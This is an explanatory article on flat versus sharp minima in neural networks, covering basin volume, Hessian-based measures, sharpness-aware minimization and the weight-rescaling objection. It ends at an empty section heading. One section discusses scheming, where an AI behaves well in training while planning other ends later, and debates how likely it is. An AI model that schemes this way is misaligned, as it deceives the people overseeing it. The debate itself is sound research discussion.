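# Flatness and sharpness of minima as measures of basin volume, and the reparameterization objection

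## What flatness, volume and the chance of being found mean

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of training examples. The trained weights, called a solution, are flat if small changes to them barely raise the loss and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. Many researchers expect flat solutions to take up more of the space of possible weights than sharp ones do, and therefore expect training to find them more often.

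Each setting of the N weights is a point in N-dimensional weight space, and the loss is the height at that point. Gradient descent starts at a random point and takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, which makes its path noisy. A minimum is a point, or a connected set of points, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

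At a minimum the slope is zero, so the shape of the surface depends on how the slope changes nearby. The Hessian, the N × N matrix H of second derivatives of the loss, records this. For a small step d away from a minimum w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ dᵀHd.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions. A step of length s from the minimum in a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs², so the loss rises steeply where the eigenvalue is large and is nearly flat close to the minimum where it is zero. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that, in practice, training often stops at points that are not quite minima and have some negative eigenvalues.

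### Many settings of the weights fit the same data

A network with two weights has one training example, for which it predicts w₁ + w₂ and the right answer is 1. With squared error the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on a straight line. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 4 across the line, where the loss curves upward, and 0 along it, where the loss is constant. The networks on the line all fit the training example perfectly, but they can give different predictions on a new one. If the prediction on the new example is w₁ − w₂, the point (0.5, 0.5) gives 0 and the point (3, −2) gives 5. Gradient descent moves straight towards the line and stops when it gets there, so the starting point determines the prediction on the new example.

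The same is true of large networks. If the output is a single number, each training example imposes at most one condition on the weights. Hebbar (2022) argues in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that a network with n weights and k training examples therefore has solution sets of at least n − k dimensions. Some of these solutions generalize poorly. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks fit the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. They were close in weight space to the network found by ordinary training, which scored 98.5%.

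Useless solutions also far outnumber useful ones when counted as functions. Belrose and Pope consider a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. About 10^430,096,561 different tables of answers agree with all 992, and the share of them that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet trained networks do generalize to new sums, so training cannot be sampling evenly from the functions that fit. One possible reason is that many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. Measuring volume in weight space would capture this difference, which counting functions misses.

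### Three things called a basin

Researchers use the word "basin" for several different regions of weight space, so how much of that space a solution fills depends on which region is measured. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, define basin volume as the size of a region in which the loss stays below a cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use "basin" only for the set of all points that flow towards such a region. Zhang and colleagues use the word both for the weights that compute one function and for the starting points from which training reaches that function.

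**Low-loss region.** This is the connected set of weights around a minimum whose loss stays below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold enlarges it.

The **prior probability** of a function f is the chance that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution, which supplies the starting weights for training, compute f. Zhang and colleagues write it as P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw, where p is the density of the initialization distribution and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the volume of the set of weights that compute f, weighted by p. For a classifier, "function" here means the list of labels that the network gives to a fixed set of inputs, so nearby weights often compute the same function. Their loss can still differ, because it also depends on how confident the network is in each label. The posterior probability is obtained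 by discarding the functions that fail on the training data and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.

A solution's **basin of attraction** is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. The chance that training finds the solution is the basin's share of the initialization distribution. The basin depends on the slopes far from the minimum and on the training algorithm.

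An invented example with a single weight shows how a sharp minimum can be more likely to be found than a flat one. Suppose the initial weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and the loss has two equally deep valleys separated by a crest at 7. Valley A is a narrow notch at the foot of a long slope, while valley B has a broad floor and short, steep sides.

| | Valley A | Valley B |
|---|---|---|
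| Bottom | 2 | 8.5 |
| Second derivative at the bottom | 20 | 0.2 |
| Low-loss region (within 0.1 of the bottom) | 1.9 to 2.1 (2%) | 7.5 to 9.5 (20%) |
| Weights that compute the same function as the bottom | 1 to 5 (40%) | 7.2 to 9 (18%) |
| Basin of attraction | 0 to 7 (70%) | 7 to 10 (30%) |

B's low-loss region is ten times as large as A's, but gradient descent ends in A more than twice as often because the long slope leads there. The floor of B also holds more than one function. Suppose the label for some new input flips at 9, while the labels on the training data stay correct up to 9.8. The function between 9 and 9.8 then fits the data and has a prior probability of 8%, but gradient descent never returns it if it runs to the bottom of the valley.

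### From low curvature to a likely result

The argument that training is likely to find flat minima has three steps. Low curvature at a minimum means that a large low-loss region surrounds it, a large region takes up a large share of weight space, and training is likely to end at a solution with a large share. In the example the last step fails, and in a real network any of the steps could fail.

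Curvature determines the size of the low-loss region only if the loss is shaped like a parabola throughout that region. In one dimension, a parabola with second derivative λ stays within ε of its minimum over a width of 2√(2ε/λ), which gives the 0.2 and the 2 in the table. A real loss surface may steepen or level out long before it reaches the threshold, and where λ is zero the formula gives an infinite width. Curvature also depends on how the network is parameterized. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a common type of network changes its sharpness without changing the function it computes.

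Solution sets generally extend to infinity, as Hebbar notes, so raw volume is a poor basis for comparison. The usual remedy is to weight each part of weight space by the chance that initialization lands there. Even a wide region then counts for little if it is far from the usual starting weights. Fan and colleagues point out that minima with small individual volumes can still dominate if enough of them behave similarly.

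The step from a region's share of the volume to its chance of being found is usually called the volume hypothesis, which has several versions. The argument for it is that volumes can differ enormously. Fan and colleagues observe that if one low-loss region is twice as wide as another along each of N weights, its volume is 2^N times as large, which for a million weights is a factor of about 10^301,030. Zhang and colleagues reason from this kind of disparity that when the prior probabilities of functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the shape of the slopes should be a secondary influence, and SGD should find each function roughly in proportion to its prior probability. In the one-weight example, the long slope could outweigh the difference in shares because the shares differed by small factors, but it could not outweigh a factor of 10^1000.

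The reasoning is plausible but has a gap. A basin of attraction is itself a volume in N dimensions, so modest distortions in each direction multiply together just as modest differences in width do. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two kinds of volume increase and decrease together.

### The separate claim that flat minima generalize

The flat-minima hypothesis is the separate claim that flatter minima perform better on data the network has not seen. Fan and colleagues list it and the volume hypothesis as two assumptions that only together explain why training yields networks that generalize. They trained some networks on all 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection and others on 1% of them. Both kinds fit the small sample. When volume was measured using the loss on that sample alone, the networks trained on all the images occupied much smaller regions, yet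 they were much better at reading new digits. Training on the small sample never produced these networks, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but the flat-minima hypothesis would wrongly predict that they read new digits worse.

The older argument for flatness is based on description length. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by corrections to its outputs. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A network with elaborate weights needs few corrections but takes many bits to send, and it has probably memorized chance patterns in the data.

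Specifying a weight more precisely takes more bits, so weights that tolerate error can be sent in shorter messages. Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight with a bell curve of acceptable values, Q, and had the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a broader distribution, P. The sender uses random bits to pick one exact value from Q and transmits it in a code based on P, which takes many bits. But once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can rerun the training, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits the sender used. The message therefore also conveys those random bits, and subtracting them leaves a net length equal to the average over Q of log(Q/P), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

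The link to volume is exact when the distributions are uniform instead of bell curves. If P is uniform over a range R and Q is uniform over a width Δ inside it, specifying a weight takes log₂(R/Δ) bits. The weight in valley A takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and the one in valley B takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Each doubling of the region's share of weight space reduces the number of bits by one.

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) uses the same idea, defining a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains ...". This definition is about volume, and the curvature measures used in most later work are stand-ins for it. The method already appears in an earlier conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. It draws a box around the current weights, with each edge as long as the error tolerance allows,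 and adds the number of bits that the box implies to the loss, so that training favors large boxes. They tested the method on a two-class problem with 200 noisy training points, where the lowest possible error rate on new points is 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with the method from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it.

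This is a small experiment, but it supports the flat-minima hypothesis. It does not support the volume hypothesis, because ordinary gradient descent did not find the better solutions by itself and went on to fit the noise.

### Why the question matters for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training while planning to pursue other ends later. One argument for the worry is that far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would prove that networks never generalize, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Volume could explain why scheming would be rare. Training would seldom produce unwanted solutions if they filled little of weight space, and Fan and colleagues did measure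 smaller volumes for networks that had also learned wrong labels. Critics who commented on Belrose and Pope's essay answer that solutions with unwanted behaviour may far outweigh the rest even after each is weighted by how strongly networks favour it. A preference for simplicity may not help either, since *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that it can favour simplistic and dangerous solutions over the intended one. The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* argues against confident forecasts in either direction, because a "random" solution has no meaning until someone specifies how solutions are sampled. Nobody can yet measure what share of a large network's weight space would produce a schemer.

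## How to measure flatness

A minimum in a space of N weights has N curvatures, and the common measures of flatness differ in how they combine them into one number. A loss with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show the differences:

L(x, y) = (xy − 1)² / 2.

The loss ½(xy − 1)² is half the squared error of a network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, when the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so the minima form a curve. The Hessian has y² and x² on the diagonal and 2xy − 1 off the diagonal, so all four entries are 1 at the minimum (1, 1). One eigenvalue there is 2, for the direction (1, 1), in which the loss rises most steeply. The other is 0, for the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve of minima.

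### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Value at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | λ₁ | 2 |
| Trace | λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N | 2 |
| Determinant | λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_N | 0 |
| Worst-case rise | largest L(w + d) − L(w) with d no longer than ρ | 0.0107 for ρ = 0.1 |
| Average rise | mean of L(w + d) − L(w) when d is random noise of standard deviation σ in each weight | 0.01005 for σ = 0.1 |

The Hessian's top eigenvalue λ₁ measures curvature only in the steepest direction. The trace adds the curvatures in all directions, so a million small curvatures can outweigh a few large ones, and negative eigenvalues reduce the total. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes it zero, however steep the other directions are. Large networks have many zero eigenvalues because their minima form connected sets, so using the determinant requires leaving out the zeros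 or adding a small constant to every eigenvalue. Volume calculations still need the determinant because a region's volume is proportional to the product of its widths.

The worst-case and average rises can be computed without second derivatives, and they reflect the shape of the loss even where it is no longer quadratic. Close to a minimum, both can be approximated from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The worst-case rise in a ball of radius ρ is about ½λ₁ρ², and the average rise under noise is about ½σ² times the trace. In the example, both formulas give 0.01, slightly below the true values.

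In a large network, the worst-case and average increases in loss can differ greatly. Suppose that 100 out of a million Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. The worst step of length ρ raises the loss by ρ²/2. A random step of the same length raises it by one ten-thousandth as much on average, because nearly all of the step lies in flat directions.

The best-known worst-case measure comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They search a box instead of a ball and compute

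100 × (max L(w + d) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)),

where each weight wᵢ can move by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1). Large weights can therefore move further, an idea that later "adaptive" measures develop in order to withstand rescaling. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so Keskar and colleagues ran ten iterations of a standard optimizer, which gives a lower bound. Their numbers are not comparable with those for a ball. A corner of a box is √N times as far from the centre as a face is, which for a million weights is a factor of a thousand.

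A large maximum might also come from a tiny part of the box. To check this, Keskar and colleagues repeated the search in random 100-dimensional slices of weight space. For one deep image classifier trained with large batches, the measured sharpness fell from 925 in the full space to 25 in the slices. The loss around such solutions rose steeply only in a subspace with perhaps 5% of the dimensions.

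The average rise in loss is the easiest measure to compute, since it takes only a few evaluations of the loss at randomly perturbed weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it on language models, with the random perturbations standing in for the many ways people modify a model's weights after training.

### Computing curvature without the Hessian

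A network with 150 million weights has a Hessian with more than 10^16 entries, far too many to store. The usual methods use only Hessian-vector products, computing Hv for a given direction v without forming H.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) explain how to compute Hv from gradients in *PyHessian*, which introduces a software package for such measurements. Let g be the gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss. The product gᵀv is a single number that depends on the weights, and its gradient is Hv. Computing Hv this way takes about as much computation as one more gradient of the loss. For the two-weight loss, g = ((xy − 1)y, (xy − 1)x). With v = (1, 0), the product gᵀv is (xy − 1)y, and its derivatives with respect to x and y are y² and 2xy − 1. At (1, 1) both equal 1, which gives the first column of H.

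This is awkward for models so large that their weights sit on many processors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, take the difference between two gradients instead:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε.

They applied this to open language models with up to 100 billion weights. If ε is too large, the result mixes in curvature from further away, and if it is too small, rounding error swamps the difference. For a v of length one, they found that the best ε is between 0.001 and 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, with typical errors of about 10^−5. In the 16-bit format that many large models use, the best ε is about 0.1, and the errors grow to about 10^−2.

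**Power iteration** estimates the top eigenvalue. It starts from a random direction v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication scales v's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the direction of greatest curvature soon dominates, and vᵀHv then gives its curvature. In the example, one multiplication turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which after rescaling gives vᵀHv = 2. Because the method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, it may return a negative eigenvalue instead of the top one.

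**Hutchinson's estimator** approximates the trace of H by averaging vᵀHv over many draws of v, with each entry of v set to +1 or −1 at random. The diagonal entries of H always appear with a plus sign, while the off-diagonal entries appear with random signs and cancel on average. In the example, v = (1, 1) gives 4 and v = (1, −1) gives 0. Their average is the correct trace, 2, but either draw alone is off by 2.

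**The Lanczos algorithm** estimates the whole spectrum, the distribution of all N eigenvalues. Like power iteration, it repeatedly multiplies a vector by H, but it keeps every result and removes from each new one its overlap with the earlier ones. After m steps it has m perpendicular directions, and restricting H to them gives an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues are quick to compute. Each of these eigenvalues represents a group of eigenvalues of H. If the starting direction was random, the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector estimates the group's share of the N eigenvalues. After adding a constant to make all the eigenvalues positive, one can estimate the logarithm of the determinant by summing the logarithms of the small matrix's eigenvalues, weighted by these shares, and multiplying by N.

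Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. After about 80 steps, it reproduced the slightly blurred spectrum to the limit of double precision. The method is slow on larger networks. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, a run from one random start on the full ImageNet dataset took about half as long as training.

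Rounding errors limit the number of steps because they make the stored directions drift away from perpendicular. The algorithm then produces extra copies of eigenvalues it has already found, which researchers call ghosts. *HessFormer* (2025) reports that measurements on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights could not go beyond ten steps for this reason. Keeping all the directions in memory and repeatedly removing their overlaps fixes the problem. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, did this for 1,200 steps on a language model with about 150 million weights. The directions filled around 750 gigabytes across 16 processors, and the method resolved eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

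Treating each layer separately and ignoring how the layers interact takes less compute. Granziol and Juarev tested this on language models and found errors as large as the quantities being measured, so curvatures measured layer by layer can misrepresent the whole network.

### The typical spectrum

Most directions around a trained network are nearly flat. In the image classifiers that Ghorbani and colleagues measured, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues stayed close to zero for almost all of training, while a few were much larger. Earlier studies of small networks had found about as many of these outliers as classes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that these large eigenvalues stand out clearly only in networks without batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network.

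Negative eigenvalues are large before training. In one classifier, the large ones disappeared within 400 steps. But for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues still totaled 0.434 in absolute value at the end of training, compared with 0.449 for the positive ones on the same scale. The trace is the difference between these totals, so it was close to zero even though the loss curved in many directions. A small trace is therefore evidence of flatness only if the negative eigenvalues are also small.

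The many eigenvalues near zero can also add up to a large total. In a classifier without batch normalization, they contributed almost half of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. The trace includes them, unlike the top eigenvalue, so the two measures can rank networks differently.

Language models have a similar spectrum. Meterez and colleagues often found about as many large eigenvalues as there are tokens in the model's vocabulary, mostly in the output layer. The rest formed a long tail in which the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^−0.65. This tail has no gap between curved and flat directions, so computing a determinant from the nonzero eigenvalues requires choosing a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. Millions of eigenvalues lie near any such cutoff, so the choice can change the result enormously.

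### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the worst-case rise into a training method, which often improves accuracy on new data. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: max L(w + d) over all d no longer than ρ.

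Searching for the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM assumes that it lies straight uphill. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the gradient g at w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
3. Compute the gradient g′ at this new point on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step with g′ in place of g, to w − ηg′, where η is the step size.

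In the two-weight example, SAM starts at (1.5, 1) with ρ = 0.1. At that point xy − 1 = 0.5, so g = (0.5, 0.75), with length 0.90. The uphill move leads to about (1.555, 1.083), where g′ is about (0.74, 1.07). With a step size of 0.1, SAM then moves from the starting point to (1.426, 0.893), while gradient descent would move to (1.45, 0.925).

The new gradient g′ is longer than g, but the change in direction matters more. To a first approximation, g′ = g + ρHg/‖g‖, so SAM adds a Hessian-vector product to the gradient by computing a second gradient. Here the added term shifts the step slightly towards shrinking x, the larger of the two weights. Gradient descent with very small steps would end at about (1.34, 0.74), where the top eigenvalue is 2.36. SAM with small steps keeps drifting along the curve of minima after reaching it, until it hovers near (1, 1), where the top eigenvalue is 2, its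 lowest value on the curve.

Each step needs two gradients, so SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Foret and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default for ρ. The exact gradient of their approximate maximum also has a term with second derivatives, which they dropped to save time. Restoring this term made the results worse in an early experiment, which suggests that SAM does not work simply by approximating its stated goal.

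*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that SAM lowers the top eigenvalue of the Hessian H if every step uses all the training data. The proofs assume that the minima form a connected surface and that the perturbation radius ρ and the step size are small. Repeated multiplication by H turns the gradient towards the direction of highest curvature, much as in power iteration, so SAM's uphill move ends up pointing in the direction in which the loss rises most.

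SAM lowers the trace if every step uses a single example. The reason is easiest to see for a network with one output and squared error. When such a network fits an example exactly, the Hessian of the loss on that example has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so its top eigenvalue equals its trace. The average of these traces over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian. The two-weight example has only one training example, so its top eigenvalue and trace are the same.

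Practical training uses batches between these extremes, where the gradient need not line up with the steepest direction and neither proof applies. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) describes using few examples for each uphill move as essential to SAM's gains in accuracy. Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors and computed a separate uphill move on each, so each move used only part of the batch.

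Watts and colleagues recently used SAM in language models to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model receives further training. If that training changes the weights by Δ, the original loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, so lower curvature should mean less forgetting. They continued the general training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments), once with SAM and once with the standard method. After both versions were trained on a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less. It also lost 40% less performance when the researchers rounded its weights to 4 bits. They used SAM only for the 50 billion tokens of general training, late in the process, so it added little to the total compute.

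*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to training on people's preferences between answers, and *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to make fine-tuning more efficient. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) combines SAM with a newer family of optimizers. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) concerns SAM's benefits for calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right.

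### Choices that change the answer

Two people can measure the same network with the same formula and get different answers, because the formula leaves several choices open.

**Radius.** At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, the parabola predicts a worst-case rise of 1 within a radius of 1, but the true rise is 1.83. In real networks, the radius can change which of two solutions counts as sharper. Keskar and colleagues used boxes of two sizes to measure the sharpness of a shallow and a deep network, both trained with large batches to classify small photographs. With the larger box, the shallow network scored 707 and the deep one 925. With a box half as wide, they scored 227 and 175. If the loss were a parabola throughout, halving the box's width would have cut every score to a quarter and left the order unchanged.

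**Data.** The Hessian is an average over examples, so a moderately large sample can be enough to estimate it. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between Hessian spectra computed from 10 million and 100 million tokens. The worst-case rise in loss depends more on the number of examples. If each small batch has its own worst perturbation, the average rise is at least as large as the rise from the single worst perturbation for all the data, and usually larger. A published worst-case rise therefore means little without the number of examples per perturbation.

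**Training or test loss.** A trained network is usually not at a minimum of the test loss, so some small steps lower that loss, and the Hessian's eigenvalues no longer determine how fast it rises. The source of the curvature can also differ between training and test data. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) splits the Hessian into a part due to the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and a part due to the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. The upper tail of the bulk of the spectrum came from the outputs' curvature on training data but from the loss's curvature on test data. Claims about where training ends up concern the training loss, so its flatness is the relevant one to measure.

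The top eigenvalue often reflects the step size as much as the solution. On a parabola with curvature λ, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and every step overshoots further than the last. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that when networks are trained on all the data at every step, the top eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. At a step size of 0.01, we would therefore expect many different networks to have a top eigenvalue near 200. With extremely small steps there is no such ceiling, and in one image classifier the eigenvalue climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) describes a greater rise for deeper networks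 and larger datasets, which complicates comparisons between networks that differ in depth or in the amount of training data.

With small batches, the top eigenvalue does not settle at 2/η, but it still depends on the step size and the batch size. Many training runs reduce the step size partway through. Cohen and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue began to rise as soon as they cut the step size in full-data training, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large eigenvalues shrink after a cut in a classifier trained on small batches. Either way, measurements from before and after a cut are not comparable.

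**Length of training.** Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With two classes, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Once a network labels every training example correctly, further gradient descent can still reduce the loss by enlarging the weights of the last layer, which pushes p towards 1 and the curvature towards zero.

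Zhang and colleagues observed the effect in a small network trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 140 passes through the data, it made no more training errors. As training continued, the labels it gave to training and test images stayed the same, but its measured sharpness kept falling. Longer training can thus make a network appear flatter without changing its answers. When comparing networks, Zhang and colleagues measured each one at the first pass with no training errors.

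## How rescaling weights changes sharpness and leaves the function alone

Every measure of flatness depends on how large the weights are, and in many networks the size of the weights is partly arbitrary. Dinh and colleagues used this to show that for any minimum of a common type of network, there is another, much sharper minimum that gives the same output for every input.

Their argument concerns networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU sits between two layers of weights, replaces negative signals with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a as well. If W₁ holds the weights before the ReLU and W₂ the weights after it, then multiplying W₁ by a and dividing W₂ by a changes nothing in the output:

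(W₂/a) · ReLU(aW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

With an input of 3, a first weight of 2 and a second weight of 5, the signal after the first weight is 6 and the output is 30. With a = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.5, the signal becomes 60, and the output is still 30.

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each signal. The biases before the ReLU must be multiplied by the same factor a, and those after it stay the same. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1. Each neuron can also have its own factor, which multiplies its incoming weights and divides its outgoing ones, as Dong and Cheng (2026) explain in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. A hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can therefore be rescaled in 1,000 independent ways.

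### How the curvature changes

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so L(aW₁, W₂/a) = L(W₁, W₂). Differentiating both sides gives the gradient at the rescaled point. Its first-layer part is 1/a times what it was, and its second-layer part is a times what it was. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

- second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of a²
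- second derivatives within the second layer grow by a factor of a²
- mixed second derivatives, with one weight from each layer, stay the same.

Rescaling changes sharpness because a step of fixed length is a larger relative change to a small weight. If we make the second layer's weights ten times smaller and the first layer's ten times larger to compensate, a change of 0.01 in a second-layer weight is ten times larger relative to that weight, and it multiplies a signal ten times stronger.

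In the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)², multiplying x and dividing y by a = 10 moves the minimum (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), where xy is still 1. The Hessian there has diagonal entries y² = 0.01 and x² = 100, and its off-diagonal entries are still 1, so its eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. A ReLU between the two weights would not change this result, because x and the input are both positive.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
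|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0107 | 0.5002 |
| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.01005 | 0.5001 |

At any minimum on this curve, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is x² + y². Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (a, 1/a) changes it from 2 to a² + 1/a², which is about a million when a is 1,000.

Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp, unless the Hessian there is entirely zero. The rescaling multiplies the first-layer weights by a positive number a and divides the second-layer weights by a. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so a nonzero Hessian has a positive trace and therefore at least one positive diagonal entry, γ. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling turns it into γ/a², which grows without limit as a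 approaches zero. If γ belongs to a second-layer weight, it becomes a²γ, which grows without limit as a increases. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, and at a minimum the trace is at least as large as the top eigenvalue, so both grow without limit too.

Rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once, so ignoring a few of the largest does not solve the problem. In a network with K layers, dividing every layer except the smallest by β and multiplying the smallest by β^(K−1) increases every second derivative that does not involve the smallest layer by a factor of β². If the Hessian has r positive eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, a large enough β raises at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen bound. With 5,000 positive eigenvalues and 100 weights in the smallest layer, at least 4,900 eigenvalues exceed the bound. Biases can reduce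 this number in deep networks.

The worst-case rise does not rely on second derivatives, so it needs a different argument. Rescaling can shrink one layer until its total length is ρ. A step of length ρ can then set that layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The worst-case rise is therefore at least the gap between the trained network's loss and the best constant answer's loss. At (10, 0.1), for example, a step of 0.1 reaches (10, 0), where the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar argument for the version of the measure that Keskar and colleagues computed in random slices of weight space.

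### Sharpness has a floor but no ceiling

In the two-weight example, x² + y² has no upper limit when xy = 1, but it cannot fall below 2. A formula in *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) helps explain why larger networks behave the same way. When a network fits every training example exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian equals the average, over the examples, of the squared length of the gradient of the network's output. Rescaling one neuron by a factor of a makes the output a times as sensitive to the neuron's outgoing weights and 1/a times as sensitive to its incoming ones. The neuron's share of the trace is therefore a²P + Q/a², where P and Q are the shares of the outgoing and incoming weights before rescaling. This sum grows without limit as a increases or approaches zero, but its minimum is 2√(PQ).

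Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove a similar result for the top eigenvalue in networks without activation functions. For a given best-fitting function, the top eigenvalue at a minimum has a lower bound that grows in proportion to the number of layers, but no upper bound. High sharpness is therefore little evidence about the function, since it may come from unevenly scaled weights, but low sharpness is more informative because some functions have no minimum that flat.

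Weight normalization writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s sets its length and v its direction. Multiplying v by any positive number leaves the network's function unchanged, without adjusting any other layer. But the curvature with respect to v falls as v grows, so rescaling v can make the nonzero curvatures along it as small or as large as one likes. Batch normalization allows the same kind of rescaling, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of weight changes that preserve a network's outputs.

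The survey also shows that the objection does not apply to networks that use the activation function tanh instead of ReLU, because their weights cannot be rescaled without changing the function. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights does preserve the function, as does swapping two neurons along with their weights, but these changes leave every eigenvalue of the Hessian unchanged.

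Transformers, the networks behind language models, allow more freedom to change the weights without changing the function than ReLU layers do. Their attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix to compute how strongly each word in a text influences each other word. The result depends only on the product, so one can multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. Many current models also encode each word's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, which removes some of this freedom. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that a rotation and a positive rescaling remain possible in each pair. An attention unit with 128 dimensions therefore still has 64 independent scale factors, so the objection also holds for these models.

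### Every low-loss region has infinite volume

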